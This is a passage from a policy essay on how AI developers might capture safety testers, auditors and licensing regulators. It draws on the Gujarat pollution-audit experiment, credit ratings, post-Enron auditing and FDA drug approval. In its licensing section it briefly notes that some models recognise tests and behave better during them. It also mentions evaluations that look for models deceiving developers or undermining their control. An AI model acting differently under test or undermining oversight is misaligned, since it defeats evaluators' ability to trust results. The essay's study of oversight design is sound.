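That accident gives developers a legitimate reason to ask how safely a government will handle a dangerous model. But a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also use the accident as an excuse to keep finding fault with the testers' security.

### Influencing a body that can't block a release

A developer can gain a lot by capturing an institute that can publish reports but can't block sales. A damning report could frighten customers and investors, or persuade legislators to pass a binding law. If it lowered the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%, the loss would be $10 billion. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, R, the developer's gain from an official's silence, would include avoiding that loss.

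A developer can also influence officials without offering them anything. An institute that tests models before release is much less useful if the models arrive late, and its staff may leave if they have nothing new to study. The developer would lose very little by hinting at a delay. Even without a hint, officials might tone down their criticism to protect the relationship.

Developers have bargained over how long the government can review their models. An earlier draft of President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews gave the government up to 90 days with each model, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final order allowed 30. The White House had postponed signing the earlier version over concerns that it would make American companies less competitive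 (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Officials may have reached that view themselves, but the change was in the direction the industry wanted.

Whether 30 days is too short depends on the test. An automated hacking test may take hours, whereas a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work can take weeks. The review ends when selected "trusted partners" get the model, so officials may learn more before the public release if those partners report problems.

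Decisions about scope are harder to observe. The order covers only models whose hacking abilities exceed a classified threshold, so a model dangerous only in biology would fall outside it, though CAISSI might test it under a separate agreement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that outside experts can't catch a mistake. Outsiders also couldn't tell if the agency quietly raised the threshold after a developer complained. The Federation proposes using research centres that already work for the Defense Department as independent assessors, because they don't depend on developers for funding. However, they depend on the government, so this would protect the tests from companies better than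 from officials.

There are security reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model attacks power stations could help criminals, and a developer could train its model to pass a published test. But those reasons don't obviously justify keeping the rules of the testing process secret. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An official had earlier given no details of how the government would report results (Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

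Secret results can also make the public feel safer than it should. Suppose 10 of 100 new models have a serious flaw, and government testers find it in 5 of them. Five flawed models reach the public if developers fix what the testers find, and all 10 do if developers ignore the findings. In both cases, developers can truthfully advertise that the government tested every model. Customers learn very little from that claim unless they also know what the testers found and what the developer did about it.

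No public evidence shows that a developer has persuaded any of these bodies to soften a finding. The British institute reported its own accident, which is mildly reassuring because an organisation that publishes embarrassing facts about itself may also publish them about others. In the United States, the lack of evidence means less, because CAISI publishes so little that a softened finding would be very hard to detect.

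### Testers whose governments promote AI or buy it

Officials can restrain their own testers without pressure from any company. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the US institute's name in 2025. In autumn 2026 it renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following an order to use "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons as one of the center's tasks. According to the same page, the center must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international standards.

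These tasks can conflict. If CAISI found a serious flaw in an American model, publishing it could help the EU AI Office justify restricting that model, and CAISI may have to oppose that kind of foreign regulation. The centre would then have a reason to stay silent even if the developer never asked it to. It has also had little stable leadership to resist such pressure, having lost one director within a week and another after three months.

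The change of mission is weak evidence of capture under the two-part test. The administration took office wanting less AI regulation, and its vice president has openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Companies may have encouraged that preference, but a new government can change an agency's purpose without their encouragement.

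Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. AISI itself has a research partnership with London-based Google DeepMind, according to its website. Such partnerships give testers knowledge they couldn't get otherwise, but they also mean that a harsh report would embarrass a company that other officials are courting.

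A government with a national champion has a further reason to regulate AI developers leniently. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the developers of general-purpose models should mostly regulate themselves. France had a promising developer in Mistral, whose advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The AI Act imposed binding duties on these developers anyway, partly because the European Parliament insisted. A regulator shared by 27 countries may be better protected from favouritism than a national one, since most member countries have no champion to defend. However, the AI Office is also responsible for supporting Europe's AI industry, so it still has a conflict of interest.

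The NSA is in the most awkward position because it runs the classified tests under the June order (Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026)), while parts of the agency have also used Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. An intelligence agency has reason to want such a model to be as capable as possible and to keep its weaknesses secret from adversaries. As a customer, it also has a strong interest in the model's security, so it may test some risks more carefully than a neutral body would, but it has much less reason to care about harms that affect only the public.

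### Governments can force developers too

In early 2026, the Defense Department insisted that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on the government. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the label while it considered the case.

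The department had a reasonable argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army uses its equipment. It could have acted on that view by buying from someone else. The label went further by threatening Anthropic's business with other military contractors, and it showed every developer that refusing the government on a safety question could be expensive.

The government's position was also inconsistent. Parts of the NSA were still using Mythos 5 until June, when White House limits ended their access (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). It is hard to believe that officials thought the company was a saboteur while an intelligence agency was running its most powerful model.

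A second confrontation came that same month, when the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. Less than two weeks earlier, the order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any authority to require permits for AI models (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). Anthropic responded to the controls by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The Commerce Department agreed to lift the controls around 1 July, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

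By mid-July, the Trump administration was also deciding which organisations could use the newest models, and had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), reprinting a CNBC report).

These episodes are poor evidence that AI companies have captured the whole US government, at least in Anthropic's case. They also show that the government leaves safety testing voluntary by choice, since it took two of the world's most advanced models off the market within days when it wanted to. A company could try to persuade officials to use that power against a rival, which would be a form of entry-barrier capture. There is no good evidence that this happened to Anthropic, and its quarrel with the administration explains its treatment well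 enough.

Coercion might make the voluntary tests more effective. TechTarget suggests that the government may unofficially require its contractors to take part in the review. That would make it harder for a developer to withhold a model from American testers. But it would work best on developers that want federal business, and officials could exempt a favoured company without changing any published rule.

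## Outside auditors and who pays them

A developer can also invite a private organisation to check its work. In September 2026, six AI companies promised the White House that they would bring in external auditors to check their safety controls and report on them. An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason not to report bad news about it. A large experiment with polluting factories in India measured how much this affects auditors' reports, and how much changes when somebody else picks and pays the auditor.

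### Why auditors go easy on their clients

A harsh report may cost an auditor the client. A falsely favourable one may cost more, but only if somebody finds out. Leaving conscience aside, honesty pays only if

q × D > p × F

where F is the future income the auditor expects from the client, p is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing it, q is the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and D is what the auditor would lose if that happened.

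Suppose an AI auditor expects another $50 million from a developer, and an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points. The report would then cost the auditor $15 million on average. If exposure for lying would cost it $100 million in other business, a 20% chance of exposure would be enough to keep it honest, because lying would cost $20 million on average. With a 10% chance, lying would cost only $10 million on average, so the auditor would make more money by lying.

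A developer that can choose among several auditors will probably avoid the ones known to be strict. Lenient auditors could then end up with most of the work, even if they are all sincere and the developer threatens no one. Similarly, a company can fund researchers who already agree with it.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting factories to submit yearly audits of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed a false report, but hardly anyone trusted the audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 for a textile plant, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

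Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

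Late in the second year, the researchers also sent checkers to some of the plants that still chose their own auditors, without warning the auditors. The table compares the share of the auditors' and the checkers' airborne particle readings that fell just below the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Checkers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
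| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, while the checkers found 59% of plants above it. Across all pollutants, the old-style auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Many firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported legal readings 18 percentage points less often at plants that hadn't hired them. The change therefore can't be explained by better auditors joining the new system.

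The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants that stayed under the old rules, and it falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator often threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but it seldom did so to plants slightly over a limit. Those plants had little reason to change, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

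Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A central pool does little if plants can still shop for a friendly auditor, and an assigned auditor might still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, though the researchers didn't randomise them. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

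### How far this carries over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that the same auditor reports differently depending on who does the hiring. The size of the effect probably won't carry over, because some of the Gujarat auditors may not have taken samples at all, whereas AI safety auditors, who usually call themselves evaluators, often took up the work out of worry about AI. Any bias among them is likely to be subtler, such as milder wording or a decision not to pursue an awkward question.

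Subtle bias is also harder to catch in AI evaluations. A second evaluator could rerun an automated hacking test on the same version of a model, just as an engineer can measure the same chimney twice. But whether a model would deceive its developer is partly a matter of judgement, and two honest teams could reach different answers. Accuracy bonuses, which pay evaluators for agreeing with a checker, would then penalise anyone who noticed something the checker had missed. Surprise repeat tests therefore seem more useful for AI.

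Random assignment requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms during the experiment, while only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and some of them have worked closely with the developers for years. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated fields for this reason. An outside body could, for example, assign each evaluator to a developer for three years and then reassign it to another.

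The largest difference is what happens after a bad report. Gujarat's regulator could shut down a plant, and even then only the plants at real risk of severe penalties cut their pollution. The EU AI Office could similarly restrict a model. In the United States, an honest audit might inform the public but change little at the developer.

### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began to charge the companies that issue bonds. Moody's switched several years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), so John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie could compare the two in a 2012 study. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

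Later evidence points the same way. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two credit-rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that the team monitoring existing ratings of complex debt securities at one agency was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings.

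The financial crisis showed the harm in having issuers pay for their own ratings. According to the official US inquiry, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Fees were only part of the reason, since almost everyone, including many investors risking their own money, underestimated how far house prices could fall.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities, a reform close to Gujarat's. The final law replaced this with a study, and the SEC never set up the board. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

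### Company audits after 2002

The US handled company audits differently. Clients kept paying their auditors, but the auditors got a supervisor. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose Enron, but the loss would presumably have been harder on the partners who handled the account. An auditor's size is therefore weak protection against pressure from a client if its staff depend on that client.

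Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body under the SEC. The board decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects the firms' work and can fine them. Listed companies pay for the board through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm can't cut off its money. Congress also restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to clients and required a committee of each company's directors to choose its auditor. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

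The inspections seem to have helped. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors in countries that blocked inspections. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the accounts more. Neither study is as convincing as a randomised experiment, because countries that blocked inspections may differ in other ways.

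Inspectors still found serious faults in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They target risky audits, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. The 2002 law also reduced competition. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox counted more than 600 small firms that stopped auditing listed companies after it passed. Those firms had done worse work on average, so their exit may have served the public. But stricter supervision of AI evaluators could similarly leave the work to a few large firms.

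Repeat checks work only if they come as a surprise. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, was doing badly in inspections when it hired people from the board. It then obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and its staff reviewed the paperwork for those audits. According to the SEC, one source was a board employee who wanted a job at KPMG. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating on internal exams. An AI developer that knew which tests an evaluator planned to repeat could prepare for them in the same way.

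The board has also become politically vulnerable. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC. A procedural rule blocked the plan in the Senate, but the SEC removed the board's chair that summer and cut its budget for 2026. A government that wants less supervision can weaken a supervisor even when compulsory fees protect it from the firms it inspects.

### The White House accord

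President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The president's AI task force met the companies in December and set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring an outside auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. They will therefore hire their auditors before agreeing on the standards. When a client objects to a finding, an accountant can point to a published rule, but an AI auditor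 hired in December may have to work out the rules with the company that hired it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Some developers have gone further by inviting embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to internal systems and staff. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access like an employee's. Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace for the team's six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information.

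METR has in the past refused payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models. It relies on donors instead. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Donations remove the direct conflict of interest that fees create, but a weaker one could arise if large donors own shares in AI companies.

Removing sensitive information can take out much of the evidence in an audit. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators tried to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and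 it applies to nearly everything on this subject, because a competitor would want a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. They still can't check METR's reasoning, which matters because METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

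Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice the budget of the British government's AI Security Institute.

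Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could survive without Anthropic's money, but Andersen could also have survived without Enron's. Accenture also sells help with AI to businesses, and in December 2025 it announced that it would train about 30,000 staff to use Anthropic's Claude models, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt its sales. After Enron, Congress restricted the mixing of auditing and consulting because of conflicts like this one.

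To its credit, Anthropic has acknowledged the problem with payment. It said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even without a law, the six companies that signed the accord could pay into a common fund and let an independent board choose the evaluators.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three test or study models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. OpenAI chose all four. According to OpenAI's announcement, the assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

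Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides workspace. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests it made and which OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

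The ban on discussing internal models is a serious limit, because a developer's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. However, Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has the power to halt a release. This makes the arrangement stronger than it looks from outside, if the committee is willing to use that power.

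*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI has agreed on the scope of Apollo's access and accepted that Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman had promised employee-level access. The agreements don't provide that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months, and the agreements fall short of this too. OpenAI's pilots may lead to something more permanent, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. For now, a company can behave better than usual during a six-week visit because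 it knows when the visit will end.

### What an unpaid evaluator can lose

An evaluator that refuses a developer's payment still needs access to do useful research, attract good staff and impress donors. If the developer can decline to invite it back, the evaluator risks losing that access by writing a harsh report.

The developers have bargained hard over these terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One possible safeguard was to bar evaluators from working at more than one developer at the same time.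 This would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

Evaluators have some bargaining power. Developers want respected names on their audits, and METR or Apollo could embarrass a company by walking out. That threat works best while there are few credible evaluators, and it will weaken if large consulting firms develop the same skills and accept terms that are easier on developers.

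Access and honest reporting may also achieve little if the findings don't carry much weight in a developer's decisions, a risk that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns of for embedded evaluations. Similarly, in Gujarat, plants with little to fear from the regulator didn't clean up.

### Private certifiers approved by government

In a 2025 paper, Dean Ball, who later advised the White House and now works for OpenAI, proposed that the government license private auditors to certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by customers who misuse their models. The government would supervise the auditors and could revoke the licences of negligent ones.

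Private certifiers could pay expert staff far more than a government agency could, which might solve much of the shortage. They could also revise their tests faster than a legislature can revise a law. The government would have to check only a few certifiers instead of every model.

Certifiers could compete for clients by being lenient. In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. A 2013 study of more than 28 million of these tests by Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, and that drivers were less likely to return to a garage that had failed them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn similarly found in 2011 that as the smaller credit rating agency Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less accurately.

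Ball would deter lenient certifiers with the threat of losing their licence, which would make D very large. This would work only if the government had a reasonable chance of catching them. A garage's mistakes show up whenever somebody retests a car, but a lenient AI certifier might go years without a disaster that exposes it. If the officials supervising it missed a weak test, the public would lose the protection of a proper test, and certification would also have weakened victims' right to sue.

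Entry-barrier capture is possible too. Certifiers would earn most of their fees from the largest developers and might write standards around those companies' practices. A start-up that couldn't meet the standards could still sell its models, since certification is voluntary, but it would face lawsuits that its bigger competitors didn't.

The Gujarat reform suggests a way to keep most of Ball's idea. Developers could still choose whether to seek certification, but the government would assign the certifier, pay it from a pool of developers' fees, and have another certifier repeat some of its tests without notice. Certifiers could then compete for future assignments on their accuracy, though developers would probably like this version less than Ball's.

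Some AI evaluators take no fee, which is the closest current arrangements come to the Gujarat reform. The biggest difference is that each developer still picks its own evaluator.

| Feature | Gujarat reform | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
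| Who pays? | A central pool, at a flat rate | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies workspace | Anthropic | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Who sets the scope? | Audit rules fixed in advance | Anthropic grants access like an employee's | Details still unsettled | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Does anyone repeat the tests without notice? | Yes, 20% of readings | No known system | No known system | No known system |
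| Does accuracy affect pay? | Yes, in the second year | No fee | No known bonus | No fee |
| Who can remove information? | Nobody; the regulator got the full report | Anthropic, but METR can disclose that it did | No settled reporting standard | OpenAI, but its board committee gets the full report |
| Who publishes? | Auditors reported to the regulator | METR | No settled reporting standard | Transluce, on released models only |
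| Who can act on a bad report? | A regulator that could close the plant | Mainly Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic | Mainly OpenAI and its board committee |

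## Licensing of frontier models

A licensing regulator could stop an AI developer from releasing a model. In the United States, an unfavorable audit can embarrass the developer but can't block the release, so developers would gain much more from capturing a licensing regulator than from capturing an auditor. A developer could gain billions from a lenient decision about its own model, and perhaps as much from a strict decision about a competitor's.

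The best-studied comparison is US drug approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs before companies may sell them since 1938.

### What needs a licence, and on what evidence

A licensing law first has to define what it covers. Drug law covers every new drug, but an AI law that covered every model would require permission for student projects. Most proposals therefore set a threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training. A developer can weaken the law by lobbying for a higher threshold or by training a model just below the existing one. An established developer that wants to burden smaller competitors can lobby for a lower threshold.

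The applicant then has to supply evidence. Drug companies pay for and run their own clinical trials, so they can compare their drug with a weak treatment or choose a measure of success that favours it. The FDA limits this by discussing trial designs in advance and reanalysing individual patients' data. An AI regulator would need similar power to rerun a developer's tests. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, which is a problem drug regulators don't face.

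Demanding more evidence can shut out small companies even if nobody intends it. Congress tightened drug law in 1962, and the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that research productivity then fell drastically at small American drug companies. Large companies suffered much less and gained sales as competition weakened. Entry-barrier capture would produce the same result, but large drug companies had fought much of the 1962 law. An established AI developer could seek this result deliberately by persuading the regulator to require tests designed around its own methods.

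### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is in AI. Suppose 100 developers each apply to release a model, and ten of the models are dangerous. Tests show that 60 models are safe and four are dangerous. They are inconclusive for the other 36, six of which are dangerous. If developers must prove safety, the regulator blocks 40 models, the ten dangerous ones and 30 safe ones. If the regulator must prove danger, it blocks only the four that tests show to be dangerous, and the other six dangerous models reach the public.

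Developers therefore have a strong interest in putting the burden of proof on the government. But a company that already sells models might prefer that developers bear it, especially if the law exempts existing models and makes only new applicants prove safety.

US drug law has used both defaults. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that a company had to wait for approval and prove that its drug worked.

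### Deadlines, appeals and revocation

A deadline for licensing decisions protects applicants from indefinite delay. But if approval is automatic when the deadline passes, an applicant gains by submitting a file that reviewers can't understand in time. Without a deadline, an established company may be able to delay a newcomer's application. Makers of brand-name drugs have often tried to delay generic versions by filing petitions with the FDA that raise scientific objections. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found in 2016 that the FDA rejected about nine in ten of these petitions, but even the rejected ones may have taken up reviewers' time.

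A licensing regime needs appeals so that courts can correct biased decisions, but appeals also favour applicants with money. A trillion-dollar developer can sue over every refusal, which may make officials reluctant to refuse it a licence, while a start-up could run out of cash before winning its case.

Revoking a licence is harder than refusing one, because people have come to depend on the product and the officials who approved it don't want to admit a mistake. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told the Senate that the staff who had approved a drug also had the most say over what to do when it proved dangerous. An AI regulator could have separate teams grant and revoke licences, but it still couldn't recall an open model, since anyone who had downloaded a copy could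 keep using it.

### Why the FDA could say no

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes much of the FDA's power to its reputation. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he describes how the agency earned the trust of doctors, scientists, journalists and members of Congress, each of whom could cause trouble for a company that attacked it. The thalidomide case made Kelsey a national hero. After that, a politician who pressed the FDA to approve a doubtful drug risked taking the blame for the next disaster. Companies also needed the FDA's goodwill for their future drugs.

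In terms of Laffont and Tirole's model, a good reputation works like a reward for honesty that the legislature doesn't have to pay. An official known for careful work has a reputation to lose by hiding bad evidence, so a company has to offer more to persuade them.

Reputation can also make an agency too cautious. A patient injured by an approved drug can appear on television, while people who die waiting for a good drug are usually impossible to identify. AIDS activists changed this in 1988 by protesting outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency soon offered faster routes to approval. An agency that guards its reputation responds to whoever can damage that reputation, so this concern protects it against companies only if other groups are watching.

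Carpenter's account rests mainly on historical records, and it's hard to know how the FDA would have behaved with a worse reputation. Its reputation also hasn't always protected the public. The FDA allowed the maker of the opioid OxyContin to state on the label that the drug's slow release was believed to reduce abuse, and the official who had overseen the review later worked for the company.

A new AI regulator would start without such a reputation. Kelsey earned hers because people learned what she had refused and why. The secrecy of American AI testing now mostly prevents people from learning about comparable decisions.

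### What fees and deadlines did to drug safety

By the late 1980s, drug companies and patients were complaining about slow reviews. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies user fees to fund its work, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines. It aimed to decide on most standard applications within 12 months, later ten, and on most urgent ones within six. It hired hundreds of reviewers, and the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's audit office.

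Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the best-known evidence of harm in 2008. They found that approvals clustered in the last two months before a deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for these approvals as for others. This estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs are withdrawn. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

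FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues corrected some of their records and still found a link. Their larger analysis, published in 2012, found a similar result. They suggested that deadlines cut short the discussions at the end of a review. Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs may take longer to review, so more of them reach the deadline.

Later work mostly supports the link between approval deadlines and safety problems. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved shortly before a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems. But products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so speed alone doesn't seem to be the danger. In 2021 Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found that regulators in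 several countries approved more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and that these drugs had more serious side effects. Company fees can't easily explain why officials rush before a holiday.

The 1992 reform's overall effect on drug safety is less clear. Congress's auditors found that companies withdrew 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the reform and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. A 2014 study led by Cassie Frank found that withdrawals and new black-box warnings together rose from 21 to 27 per 100 drugs, though doctors and regulators may also have become better at detecting harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn had led to the loss of at most 56,000.

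If that estimate is roughly right, the reform as a whole doesn't meet the two-part test for capture, even though industry helped negotiate it. Unlike an auditor, the FDA doesn't lose a customer when it refuses an application, because companies can't seek approval elsewhere. But fees give the industry some power every five years, when it negotiates new performance goals with the FDA before Congress renews the law.

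The drug evidence favours giving AI reviews a deadline that officials can extend when they find something worrying. If the deadline passes before they decide, the developer should still have to wait. Under the voluntary 30-day federal review, the developer can go ahead when the time is up, even if testers still have unanswered questions.

### Nuclear power and the cost of caution

Critics of AI licensing often point to nuclear power, where American companies have built very few reactors since the 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in the 1970s to separate regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, charges applicants by the hour for reviewing their designs. Few start-ups could survive the cost and delay that NuScale, a developer of small reactors, faced. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing one application.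 The NRC took more than three years to finish the technical review and over two more to certify the design.

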